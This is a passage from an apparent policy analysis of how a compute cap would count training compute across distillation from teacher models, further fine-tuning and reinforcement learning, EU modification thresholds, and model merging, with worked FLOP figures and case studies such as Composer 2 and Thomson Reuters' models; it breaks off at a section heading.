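A compute cap is meant to limit ability, so the case for counting a teacher's compute depends on how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation as passing skills from large models to small ones "with minimal performance loss", although the Forum's own advice on counting compute leaves teachers out. Epoch AI also considers the teacher's compute largely responsible for what a student can learn.

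Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute used for the original training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the position that developers should count all the compute a project uses, and treats leaving out the teacher's compute as a loophole.

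This is a good argument for counting some of the teacher's compute, but a weaker one for counting all of it. If distillation is worth a fivefold increase in compute, as in the earlier illustration for broad ability, the student in the example performs like a model trained without a teacher on 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting none of the teacher's compute understates that figure by a factor of five, while the full-ancestry count overstates it by a factor of about 55.

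The output count for soft labels, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, is very close, but only by coincidence. A teacher with half as many active parameters would lower the total to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, even if the student learned just as much from it.

### The attribution problem

There is no agreed way to convert the ability a student gains from a teacher into FLOP. Erben and colleagues imagine an inspector with complete records of every model that helped to train another. The inspector would first have to work out how much the helpers' own training improved the data they produced, which is already very hard. Even if an experiment then showed that one teacher had raised a student's average score by five points, the inspector would have no accepted way to convert those points into FLOP.

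Distillation saved R1's students far more compute on mathematics than on graduate-level science, which suggests that no single rate exists. Epoch AI adds that training methods interact, so a model's gain from reasoning training may depend on the strength of its base model and of the reward model that scores its answers. A teacher's contribution may therefore not be a separate quantity.

Supporters of a ban can reply that they do not need to apportion ability. They can overcount on purpose, for the same reason that Scher and colleagues prefer a cap that is plainly too strict. Overcounting burdens harmless students, but under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement the Coalition Technical Body may exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even for runs above the main limit. With such exemptions, a full-ancestry count might be tolerable for narrow systems. The exemptions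 would do little for a general-purpose student like the one in the example, whose ability is what is in dispute.

A rougher solution would be for the regulator to multiply a student's own compute by a fixed factor, such as five, if the student learned from a much larger model. This would be easy to calculate and would bring the example's student to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the cap. But the factor would be wrong for many students, and the regulator would have to revise it as distillation improved.

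### Teachers with secret compute

Many developers reach the teacher only through an API, which lets them send questions to another company's model and receive answers, but not see its hardware or training records. The problem is worse when there are many teachers. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

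One reply is to accept estimates, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* recommends, including for queries to an API. A bad estimate is less likely to change the result of a full-ancestry count than that of an output count. If the estimate of the example teacher's training compute were off by up to a factor of ten, the true figure would lie between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the student would exceed the cap even at the low end. Under a full-ancestry count, estimates need to be precise only for teachers near or below the cap.

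The output count is harder to get right, because it depends on the teacher's active parameters and on how much text the seller discarded. If the teacher used 140 billion parameters per token instead of 100 billion, writing the same trillion tokens would raise the student's total from 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP to the cap. A buyer who knew only how many tokens had arrived could not tell the two cases apart. Governments could require owners of large models to report these figures confidentially to a regulator, but that only helps when the owner is within their jurisdiction.

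### Chains of teachers

A teacher may have learned from an older model, which learned from another before it, so critics of counting the compute of every ancestor object that the tracing never ends. Aguirre would stop it wherever a person has significantly changed the material. Simple arithmetic also helps answer the objection.

The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold each year, so a leading model's predecessors were usually much smaller. If every model in a chain had one teacher that took a quarter of its own compute, even an endless chain would add only:

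1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3

of the latest model's compute. An inspector could stop after a generation or two and lose very little.

Distillation often runs the other way, from a large model to a small one, and then the total can rise sharply at any link in the chain, because a small teacher might itself have had a very large teacher. In that case the largest ancestor accounts for most of the total, so the inspector has to find that model and can ignore most of the others. This is less work than reconstructing the whole family tree, but the inspector has to know where to look.

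### Web text written by models

New models also learn from AI-written text without anyone intending it, because so much of it is now on the web. A strict full-ancestry count with a cap of 10^24 FLOP could outlaw almost any model trained on recent web pages, since some of those pages were written by models far above the cap. Erben and colleagues point out that it would also be hard to guess which model wrote a given passage.

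The usual answer is to exempt public material, as the EU does for synthetic data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* would exclude existing open resources, except those the developer recently released, so a developer could not reduce its total by publishing its data. But public material also includes datasets made specifically to train models, such as UltraFeedback.

A minimum percentage would not separate the two, because it could cover a model trained on a lot of stray web text and exclude one trained on a small set of excellent worked solutions. R1's students gained a great deal from about 4 billion tokens, which would be less than 0.03% of this student's 15 trillion. A 1% threshold would be 150 billion tokens, more than 35 times as much.

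A rule could instead count the teacher's compute if someone generated the text to train a model. That is closer to what matters for a ban, but it would depend on data suppliers keeping honest records.

### How much data generation can add

Microsoft's phi-4 is a useful test of the output count because it learned from so much synthetic text. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes this text as more than a substitute for human writing, because generated text can lead a model through a subject in small steps and resembles the answers the model will later have to write.

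Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case, and estimates that generating the text added a quarter to the model's training compute. Even an addition that large would rarely change whether a model was legal. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would matter only if the model's own training took between 8 × 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, since a model trained with less would stay under the cap and one trained with more would already be illegal.

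For smaller amounts of text, the output count includes very little of the teacher's compute. The teacher in the example could write 4 billion tokens, as much as R1's students learned from, with 8 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the cap. The output count depends on how much the teacher wrote, but a student can learn a lot from a small amount of text.

Models also help to prepare data in ways that involve little writing, such as grading documents, filtering out bad ones and adding missing steps to solutions. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, had other models create practice environments, including the tasks, tools and marking criteria. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. If the teacher in the example graded all 15 trillion tokens before training, that would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as producing soft labels for them. Inspectors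 therefore need a rule on whether an output count includes reading. Without one, two inspectors could get totals for the same student that differ by a factor of four.

### The advice to the European Commission

Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to produce soft labels, but not the compute used to generate reusable synthetic text or train the teacher. They would exempt the teacher's training only if the teacher is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change. If two models train together and each improves the other, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both. An example is a generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fakes and the other learns to detect them.

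Under this advice, the student that learned from a trillion tokens of text totals 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and is legal, while the soft-label student totals 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and is illegal.

One reason for leaving generated text out of the count is that developers select it in different ways. A developer might keep the best of 10 answers or the best of 100. The chosen answer could be identical, but the second method would use ten times as much compute. Erben and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent amount of compute per sample. The European Commission avoided the problem by counting every sample generated, which works as long as the developer knows how many there were.

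The reason for counting soft labels is less convincing. The study's test is whether the data depends on the student's current state, which it does in on-policy distillation. But a frozen teacher run on a fixed text gives the same probabilities whichever student is being trained, so a developer could in principle store and reuse them.

The practical obstacle to saving soft labels is storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the soft labels for 15 trillion tokens would fill about 3 million terabytes. A developer who kept only the few most likely tokens at each position would need far less. Whether a developer saves soft labels or text therefore depends partly on convenience, so the distinction is a weak basis for deciding whether a model is legal.

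The advice also does not cover teachers that are still training while the student learns from them, as happened with one of Meta's Llama 4 models. Such a teacher is not frozen, but its training may not benefit from the student.

Erben and colleagues treat attribution as unsettled and do not claim that their count captures what a student inherits. They were advising on a threshold that triggers duties, and the regulator can designate a capable model that the count misses. Leaving out data that is hard to audit is reasonable for that purpose. A ban with the same rule would not limit learning from text, which is the form of distillation open to anyone who can buy a stronger model's answers.

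### Teachers that exist when a ban begins

Once a cap of 10^24 FLOP is in force, no new model can lawfully exceed it, so the argument over very large teachers is mostly about models that already exist when the ban begins.

The number of such models grows with every year of delay. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, including 81 above 10^26.

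Governments could not simply remove these teachers. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest open models are only about a terabyte and easy to copy. A country that deleted a model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett, who also worked on the draft by Scher and colleagues, would let people keep running existing models under a ban, on the grounds that those models are not catastrophically dangerous.

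A full-ancestry count would outlaw every new student of these models, however small or harmless, while the teachers stayed legal. For example, a hospital could lawfully run a very large old model to summarise its notes, but nobody could train a small model on those summaries without an exception. Under an own-run count, any number of developers could train students of the old models, using compute up to the cap for each one, and the teachers' abilities would spread.

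The harm from that spread would depend on the teacher. If anyone can already download the teacher, a weaker student adds little danger by itself. The student matters more if the teacher was closed, because the teacher's owner could refuse customers or withdraw the service, whereas nobody can restrict or withdraw a student whose weights are public. A small student also runs on cheaper hardware, which inspectors are less likely to monitor.

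A student can also be a starting point for further training. Scher and colleagues allow up to 10^23 FLOP of further training on an old model, but a new student of that model could be trained with ten times as much.

A treaty could list the existing models above the cap by name, record an agreed compute figure for each and specify which of them developers may use as teachers. Scher and colleagues mention, as a precedent for strict limits, that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed individual ships for scrapping. Inspectors could stop tracing a model's ancestry when they reached a model on the list. The list would be long, but much easier to agree on before hundreds more models exist. Unlike the ships, the models would survive, so the list could only govern how people used them.

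Whether governments can let people run existing models also depends on what those models can teach. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to develop another model that is directly harmful. If an existing teacher could produce such a student within the cap, the teacher would meet that definition too, and the reason for letting people run it would disappear. Governments would then have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Barnett expects controlling use to be far harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

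## Fine-tuning and repeated modification

Many strong models would stay in circulation under a ban, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it further instead of distilling it into a new model. The EU and California add the compute for this further training to the compute already used to produce the weights, while Scher and colleagues' draft sets a separate limit for each training run. To judge these rules, drafters need to know how much a modest amount of further training can change a model, and what happens when several parties modify it in turn.

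### How further training changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of questions with good answers and adjusts all the weights slightly to make those answers more likely. This again takes about 6 · P · D FLOP, where D is now the number of tokens in the examples. Tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains far fewer numbers. The developer freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses:

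W + B · A

Here B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. A table W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W.

The saving in computation is much smaller. Every token still passes through the whole model, and the training signal still passes back through it. The developer only avoids calculating adjustments for the frozen weights, so training takes about four operations per parameter per token instead of about six. An inspector who entered only the trained parameters into the usual formula would get a figure more than a hundred times too low.

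In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its own attempts before it can train on them. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) adds the usual two operations per parameter for writing each token to the six for training on it. For T tokens of attempts, this gives:

C ≈ 8 · P · T

If a model with 30 billion active parameters generates attempts totaling 100 billion tokens and is trained on all of them once, the total is 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of which goes to generation. If the developer trains it on only a quarter of those tokens, generation still takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP but training takes only 4.5 × 10^21, so generation accounts for more than half the compute.

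In reinforcement learning, using another large model to score attempts adds to the total training compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) separates the compute used to generate attempts, update the model and run the models that give feedback, and recommends that developers report this breakdown along with the total.

The compute total depends on which of these parts a rule covers. Under the EU's narrower count, which applies to models without systemic risk, a developer could argue that the compute used to write attempts is excluded because it does not contribute directly to parameter updates.

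### What small additions have achieved

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1-Zero are the best-known examples of large gains from relatively little additional compute. o1 improved on science questions and scored 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks spending the same extra compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the results.

Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026 extend the pattern to more models. They compare pre-training loss, which is lower when a base model predicts text better, with an index of general capability that Anthropic calculates. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists several of them:

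| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which fits Epoch AI's guess that they share a base model. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pre-training than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

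*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of a training budget to give reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These models are tiny, so the percentages may not hold for large ones, but the share grew steadily with the budget.

Some companies already go well beyond those shares when they build on someone else's model. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, released Composer 2, a programming model it had trained from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor employee, said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, according to Digital Applied (2026). For the next version, Composer 2.5, *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's own share at 85%. Cursor's share in both cases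 covers further pre-training on code as well as reinforcement learning.

### Why a plain sum can mislead

A cumulative count usually weights every FLOP equally. Suppose a base model took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train and its developer has another 10^23 to use. The total will be 10^24 whether the developer continues pre-training the model or trains it to reason, but evidence from o1 suggests that reasoning training would improve the model far more.

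A regulator could multiply post-training compute by some weight before adding it to the total, but nobody knows what the weight should be. If reasoning training with 10% of the original compute improved a model as much as tripling the pre-training compute, each FLOP of reasoning training would have to count 20 times. If it improved the model as much as a tenfold increase, the weight would be 90. The weight would also depend on the skill measured, since reasoning training helps more with mathematics than with recalling facts.

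The weight would shrink as developers used more reinforcement learning. When a developer has split its budget optimally between the two stages, the last FLOP is worth the same in both, since otherwise moving compute from one to the other would help. The large return on o1's extra training probably reflects how little reasoning training GPT-4o had received. A plain sum is therefore most misleading for older base models with little post-training, and less so for models whose developers have balanced the two stages.

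Scher and colleagues limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their general limit, which crudely amounts to counting each post-training FLOP ten times. This suits the older models they had in mind but fits a new model less well, because some of its reinforcement learning may add no more capability per FLOP than its pre-training.

A count that ignored post-training would now miss most of the compute in some commercial models, though leaving it out seemed reasonable before reasoning models appeared. *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, a 2024 policy paper, called measuring fine-tuning compute impractical because people fine-tune the same base model many times, often without the original developer's involvement. That practical difficulty remains. The paper mentioned only one exception to the rule that fine-tuning uses little compute, a robotics model whose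 fine-tuning took about twice as much compute as its pre-training. Composer 2 is a second, much larger exception.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Commission thinks a downstream modifier should take on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

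The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With a fixed threshold, a company could become a provider by tuning a large model on a set of documents, but not by tuning a small model on the same set.

A modifier that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the heavier duties for such models.

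If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) otherwise.

The substitute is usually stricter. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP before becoming a provider, about 90 times as much as one that does not. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to find out how much compute the original used, but its developer gains nothing by telling them.

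Now suppose a second company tunes this same original with 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The addition is 22% of the original's compute, which is less than a third, but the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. The result depends on who does the tuning and which version of the guidelines applies:

| Who tunes the model | Version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | Final | Heavier duties, because all the training belongs to one model |
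| Another company that knows the original's compute | Final | Not a provider under the one-third test |
| Another company that cannot know or estimate it | Final | A provider, because 2 × 10^24 exceeds 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Another company that knows the original's compute | Draft | A provider with the heavier duties, because the total exceeds 10^25 |

In the second row, the modified model is over the threshold, but nobody clearly owes the heavier duties because the original provider's model never reached 10^25 FLOP and the modifier is not a provider.

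The AI Office had anticipated this in its April 2025 draft, which added the two amounts whenever the modifier knew, or should have known, the original's compute. It reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original for systemic risk, because it was below the threshold. The modifier would therefore have had to assess the whole model, not just the changes. The final guidelines drop this test without explanation. The Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, but it would first have to decide who counted as its provider.

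For a single modification, the gap affects few models. If the original model took less than 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, adding a third of that compute cannot bring the total above 10^25. If the addition exceeds a third, the modifier becomes a provider and has to include the original's training compute in its cumulative count.

Repeated modification widens the gap. Suppose four companies in turn each increase a model's training compute by just under a third, starting from 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The total reaches about 1.26 × 10^25, though no company has reached the one-third threshold. This assumes that "the original model" means the version each company received. The guidelines do not specify this, and if the term means the first model in the series, the total would exceed 10^25 only after a fifth company's modification.

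The draft also set fixed thresholds for modifiers: about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for those with systemic risk. The final rule raises the second threshold to 2 × 10^25 FLOP for an original model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Under this rule, a modifier can use more compute on a larger base model without becoming a new provider.

When the Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, it expected few modifications to use as much as a third of the base model's training compute. Composer 2 appeared eight months later. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute to modify Kimi K2.5 as was used to train it, or about nine times the threshold. The combined total would exceed 10^25 FLOP if training Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Since Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, that would mean training on about 13 trillion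 tokens, which is not unusual for a model of this kind.

The one-third test would be a poor basis for a compute cap because it identifies changes large enough to justify new paperwork, whereas a cap limits the total compute behind the finished model. A modification that uses 1% of the original training compute can still take a model over a cap.

### Limits on each run, actor or lineage

A limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training could apply to each run, as in Scher and colleagues' draft. It could also apply to all the further training one actor does on a given base model, or to a lineage, meaning all the further training between the base model and a particular finished model. Five modifications of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each would stay within a per-run limit, but they total 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP and could exceed the limit under either of the other two rules.

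| How the five modifications happen | Further training in the most heavily modified model | Limit per run | Limit per actor | Limit per lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, each building on the last | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | All legal | Illegal from the second | Illegal from the second |
| Five companies, each building on the last | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP | All legal | All legal | Illegal from the second |
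| One company, five separate versions of the base | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | All legal | Illegal from the second | All legal |
| Five companies, five separate versions | 9 × 10^22 FLOP | All legal | All legal | All legal |

Only the lineage limit matches the compute used to train the finished models. The run limit allows any number of additional training runs. The actor limit can be too loose, letting five companies produce a heavily trained model between them, or too strict, stopping one company from making five lightly tuned versions for different customers.

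A limit on compute per run also needs a definition of a run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications. The limit would allow far more compute if an inspector counted each round as a separate run instead of counting the whole process as one.

A lineage limit has to distinguish a chain of modifications from separate branches. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says the company built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint it used for Composer 2. The two models are therefore separate branches of Kimi K2.5, and a lineage count for Composer 2.5 should leave out the compute used to train Composer 2, unless Composer 2 contributed in another way, such as by generating training data.

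The main drawback of a lineage limit is that it leaves less compute for later developers. If one company uses 9 × 10^22 FLOP to modify a model, only 10^22 FLOP remains for everyone who builds on that version. A hospital that wanted to adapt it heavily would have to go back to the base model and lose the company's improvements. Small, harmless adjustments would also add up toward the limit, so a regulator might want to exempt very small ones, perhaps with a ceiling on their total.

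A treaty may need to start counting compute at different points for old and new models. For a model begun under the ban, the general cap could apply to the whole lineage, including pre-training, without a separate limit for later changes. For older models already above the cap, the treaty would have to count further training from zero, starting on an agreed date.

### A real set of accounts

Thomson Reuters, a company that sells legal, tax and news information, has published unusually detailed compute figures for two models it built from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, calculate each stage with the EU's hardware formula. For the second stage of reinforcement learning on the larger model, 224 chips ran for 494,208 seconds, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second and an estimated utilisation of 56%:

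224 × 494,208 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.56 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

| Stage | Thomson-1.0-Large (FLOP) | Thomson-1.0-Small (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 2.5 × 10^23 | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 5.4 × 10^21 | 6.8 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning, first stage | 3.8 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, second stage | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^22 |
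| Running other models to score attempts | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Total | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

Whether the small model is allowed under Scher and colleagues' post-training limit depends on what counts as a run. Each of its stages is below 10^23 FLOP, even with the scoring included, but together they exceed it. The model would be allowed if each stage counted as a run and forbidden if the whole project did. The large model would be forbidden either way, because two of its stages each exceed the limit.

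The totals are uncertain because Chen and colleagues put utilisation in continued pre-training at 85%, far above the usual range of 20% to 60%. That figure may reflect how busy the chips were more than how many useful operations they performed. If utilisation were 30% throughout, the large model's total would fall to about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP and the small model's to about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The small model would then be within a limit of 10^23 FLOP even if the whole project counted as one run.

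Chen and colleagues conclude that neither model reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but they count only their own training. The EU's cumulative count would also include the training of the Qwen models. The larger Qwen model has 17 billion active parameters. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, that took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total for Thomson-1.0-Large would then be about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the figure Chen and colleagues used but still below the threshold, as they concluded.

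Thomson Reuters' additions would then be about 13% of the original's compute, too little to make it a provider under the one-third test. If it could not estimate the original's compute, the substitute threshold would apply, and its additions would be about 14 times that threshold.

The final training run for the large model cost less than $450,000 in chip time, although the whole project cost about $40 million. Chen and colleagues report that the average score across 24 tests or groups of tests rose from 73.0 for the Qwen model to 78.5, one point below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. About a third of that rise came from a single test of political neutrality. Thomson Reuters also wrote many of the legal tests, but the average on seven public legal benchmarks rose too, from 63.2 to 69.6. The gains were concentrated in the skills the company had chosen to train, while mathematics was almost unchanged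 and programming became slightly worse.

The intermediate model Snowdon-1.0-Large shows that the compute used for a modification can be a poor measure of its effect. To change the values that the Qwen model expressed, its developers used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/900 of the compute later used for Thomson-1.0-Large. The political neutrality score rose from 51.5 to 85.3, but the score in safety tests with adversarial prompts fell from 95.9 to 78.8. Further training brought the safety score back up to 93.4 in Thomson-1.0-Large. No plausible compute threshold for modifiers would have covered Snowdon, even though its training affected the model's safety more than the much larger training that followed affected its performance in mathematics.

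### Who answers for the total

Three companies contributed to Composer 2. According to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Cursor trained Moonshot's base model further on a platform run by Fireworks, which hosted the reinforcement learning. Under a ban, each company could reasonably argue that another should be responsible for the total training compute.

The original developer is poorly placed to do so. Once it has released the weights, it may not know who is training them, let alone be able to stop them. The European Commission accepts that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. It treats control over the weights as an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes one through another company's API.

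Holding each company responsible only for its own share would be easy to administer, but like the actor limit, it would let the total exceed the cap even if every company complied.

Under a ban, the clearest party to hold responsible is whoever starts the run that would take the total over the cap. Inspectors need to stop that run, and its developer can decide not to begin it. The AI Office's draft similarly made the modifier responsible for the combined total.

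This rule could be harsh on a company that relied on a wrong figure. Suppose a developer reports 7 × 10^23 FLOP for a base model that really took 9.5 × 10^23. A second company adds 2 × 10^23, believing the total is 9 × 10^23, but the true total is 11.5 × 10^23, which exceeds a cap of 10^24. A fairer version would hold the last company responsible for the total and every earlier one for the accuracy of the figure it passed on. The company that hosts the training could refuse to start a run until it had received those figures. It also has its own records of how long its chips were in use.

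Counting compute across modifications depends on companies disclosing which models they built on. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2, and that the connection came out only after Moonshot's employees examined the model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission a mistake.

Each generation of further training reduces the base model's share of the total compute but not the amount of compute that went into it, and the newest weights still descend from that training. Chen and colleagues argue that after a few generations, it matters little that a developer started from someone else's open-weight model. That may be fair when judging a company's independence, but it does not work for a compute cap. A regulator could let old compute expire after enough further training, but no experiment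 has yet shown whether, or how quickly, its contribution fades.

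## Merging models and adding up their compute

Developers can fine-tune a base model into dozens of separately improved versions. A developer can then merge several of these into one model with almost no further computation. Averaging four models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 at peak speed can do in less than a millisecond. Nearly all the compute behind a merged model went into training its constituents, the models that the developer combined. A counting rule therefore has to specify how to add up the constituents' training compute, much of which they may share.

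### How developers combine models

The simplest method averages checkpoints from one training run. If θ₁ to θₙ are the model's weights at n points in the run, the merged model uses their mean:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

The formula applies to each weight separately. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model for businesses, says that training moves the weights partly at random and that averaging smooths out this noise.

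Developers can also average models that they tuned separately, which researchers call a model soup:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

The shares w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. Giving a coding specialist a larger share usually improves the merged model's code, but it leaves less for the other specialists.

Task arithmetic uses the changes that fine-tuning made. Subtracting the base model's weights from a specialist's weights gives a task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base. The merged model is:

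θ = θ_base + λ · (α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₙτₙ)

Here λ scales all the changes together and each α scales one of them. A positive α adds what a specialist learned, and a negative α subtracts it, which can weaken an unwanted skill. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.56 in one specialist and 0.48 in another. Averaging the specialists gives 0.52. Adding both changes in full gives 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.54, while adding the first and subtracting the second gives 0.58.

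*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes two refinements. TIES drops the smallest changes to the weights. If the remaining changes raise a weight in some specialists and lower it in others, TIES keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. DARE deletes a random fraction p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the expected size of each change stays the same.

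A developer can instead assemble a mixture-of-experts model, which keeps some of each specialist's layers intact. A small network called a router decides how much each specialist contributes to each token:

y = r₁E₁(x) + r₂E₂(x) + … + rₙEₙ(x)

*Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) describes a merging method in which the developer fine-tunes only certain layers of a base model on different datasets, then places the tuned copies of those layers side by side. A router assigns a weight to each copy's output. The merged model has more parameters than any of the specialists, whereas averaging methods produce a model the same size as each specialist.

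### Why most merges need a shared base

Two networks can do the same job with their internal units in a different order. If the first unit responds to cats and the second to dogs in one network, but the order is reversed in the other, averaging the networks' weights produces two units that respond weakly to both. Fine-tuned versions of one base model avoid this problem because fine-tuning usually leaves each unit in roughly the same role.

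Yadav and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers could average two networks without losing accuracy if the networks had shared part of their training, but accuracy could collapse if they had trained entirely separately. Methods exist for matching up the networks' units before averaging, though the large studies of merged language models use specialist models built from the same base model.

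Even similar models can merge poorly. In tests on a decision-making model, *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) added a specialist's task vector to a version trained with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. The merged models kept 77% of the specialist's gains on average, but their general accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Cohere started every specialist from the same instruction-following model and gave each some data from the others' fields. It concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was.

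For a counting rule, this means that the constituents of a typical merge share their most compute-intensive training, the pre-training of the base.

### What a merged model keeps

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, which had between 1 billion and 64 billion parameters. They merged two to eight specialists at a time and compared each merged model with the specialists on their own tasks. The merged models usually did worse. With 8-billion-parameter models, a merge of two specialists reached 66% of the specialists' performance, and a merge of eight reached 39%. When the base model had already been trained to follow instructions, the figures were 91% and 86%.

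Merged models tend to lose some skill in each speciality, but they generally beat the base on tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. On those tasks, merges of more than six large specialists with an instruction-tuned base even beat a single model trained on all the specialists' tasks together.

Cohere used merging to build a product, Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. It fine-tuned six specialist models, in code, safety, mathematics, multilingual tasks, long documents and answering from retrieved documents. It averaged them, used the result as the starting point for six new specialists trained with reinforcement learning or similar methods, and averaged those too. It then trained the merged model further to improve its style. Cohere reports that merging kept reasoning performance within a few percentage points of the reasoning specialists on most benchmarks. It also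 tried more complex merging methods, but they brought no significant improvement.

Recent results are similar. *CoMerge* (2026) tested simple averaging on five categories of task, where a score of 1.0 means matching the specialist for that category. The scores ranged from 0.72 to 1.01 and averaged 0.91.

### Whether a merge can beat its best constituent

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested this with models that other people had tuned for many purposes. The study merged up to twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four base models and averaged the accuracy over 16 benchmarks. The table gives the results for task arithmetic with all twelve versions, in percentage points.

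| Base model | Merge compared with the base | Merge compared with the best constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.7 | +1.5 |

The merge beat its best constituent in three of four cases. The Qwen results look better than they are, because even the best fine-tuned version of each Qwen model scored below the base model. The three successful merges each gained less than one point over the base model or the best constituent, whichever scored higher.

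Task arithmetic was the only one of the six methods with consistent gains. One newer method lowered average accuracy by more than 5 points when it merged all twelve versions. The same method also produced the largest improvement on any single test, 13% on PROST, which measures physical reasoning.

A merged model can outperform its source models at some skills but not others. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes an agent model with 35 billion parameters, reports averaging a specialist in long tasks with a more broadly skilled model. The merged model beat both on AutomationBench. On WildClawBench it scored 48.3, between the source models' 50.8 and 45.3. Further training raised its score to 49.2, still below the better source model.

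### How the gain depends on size and number

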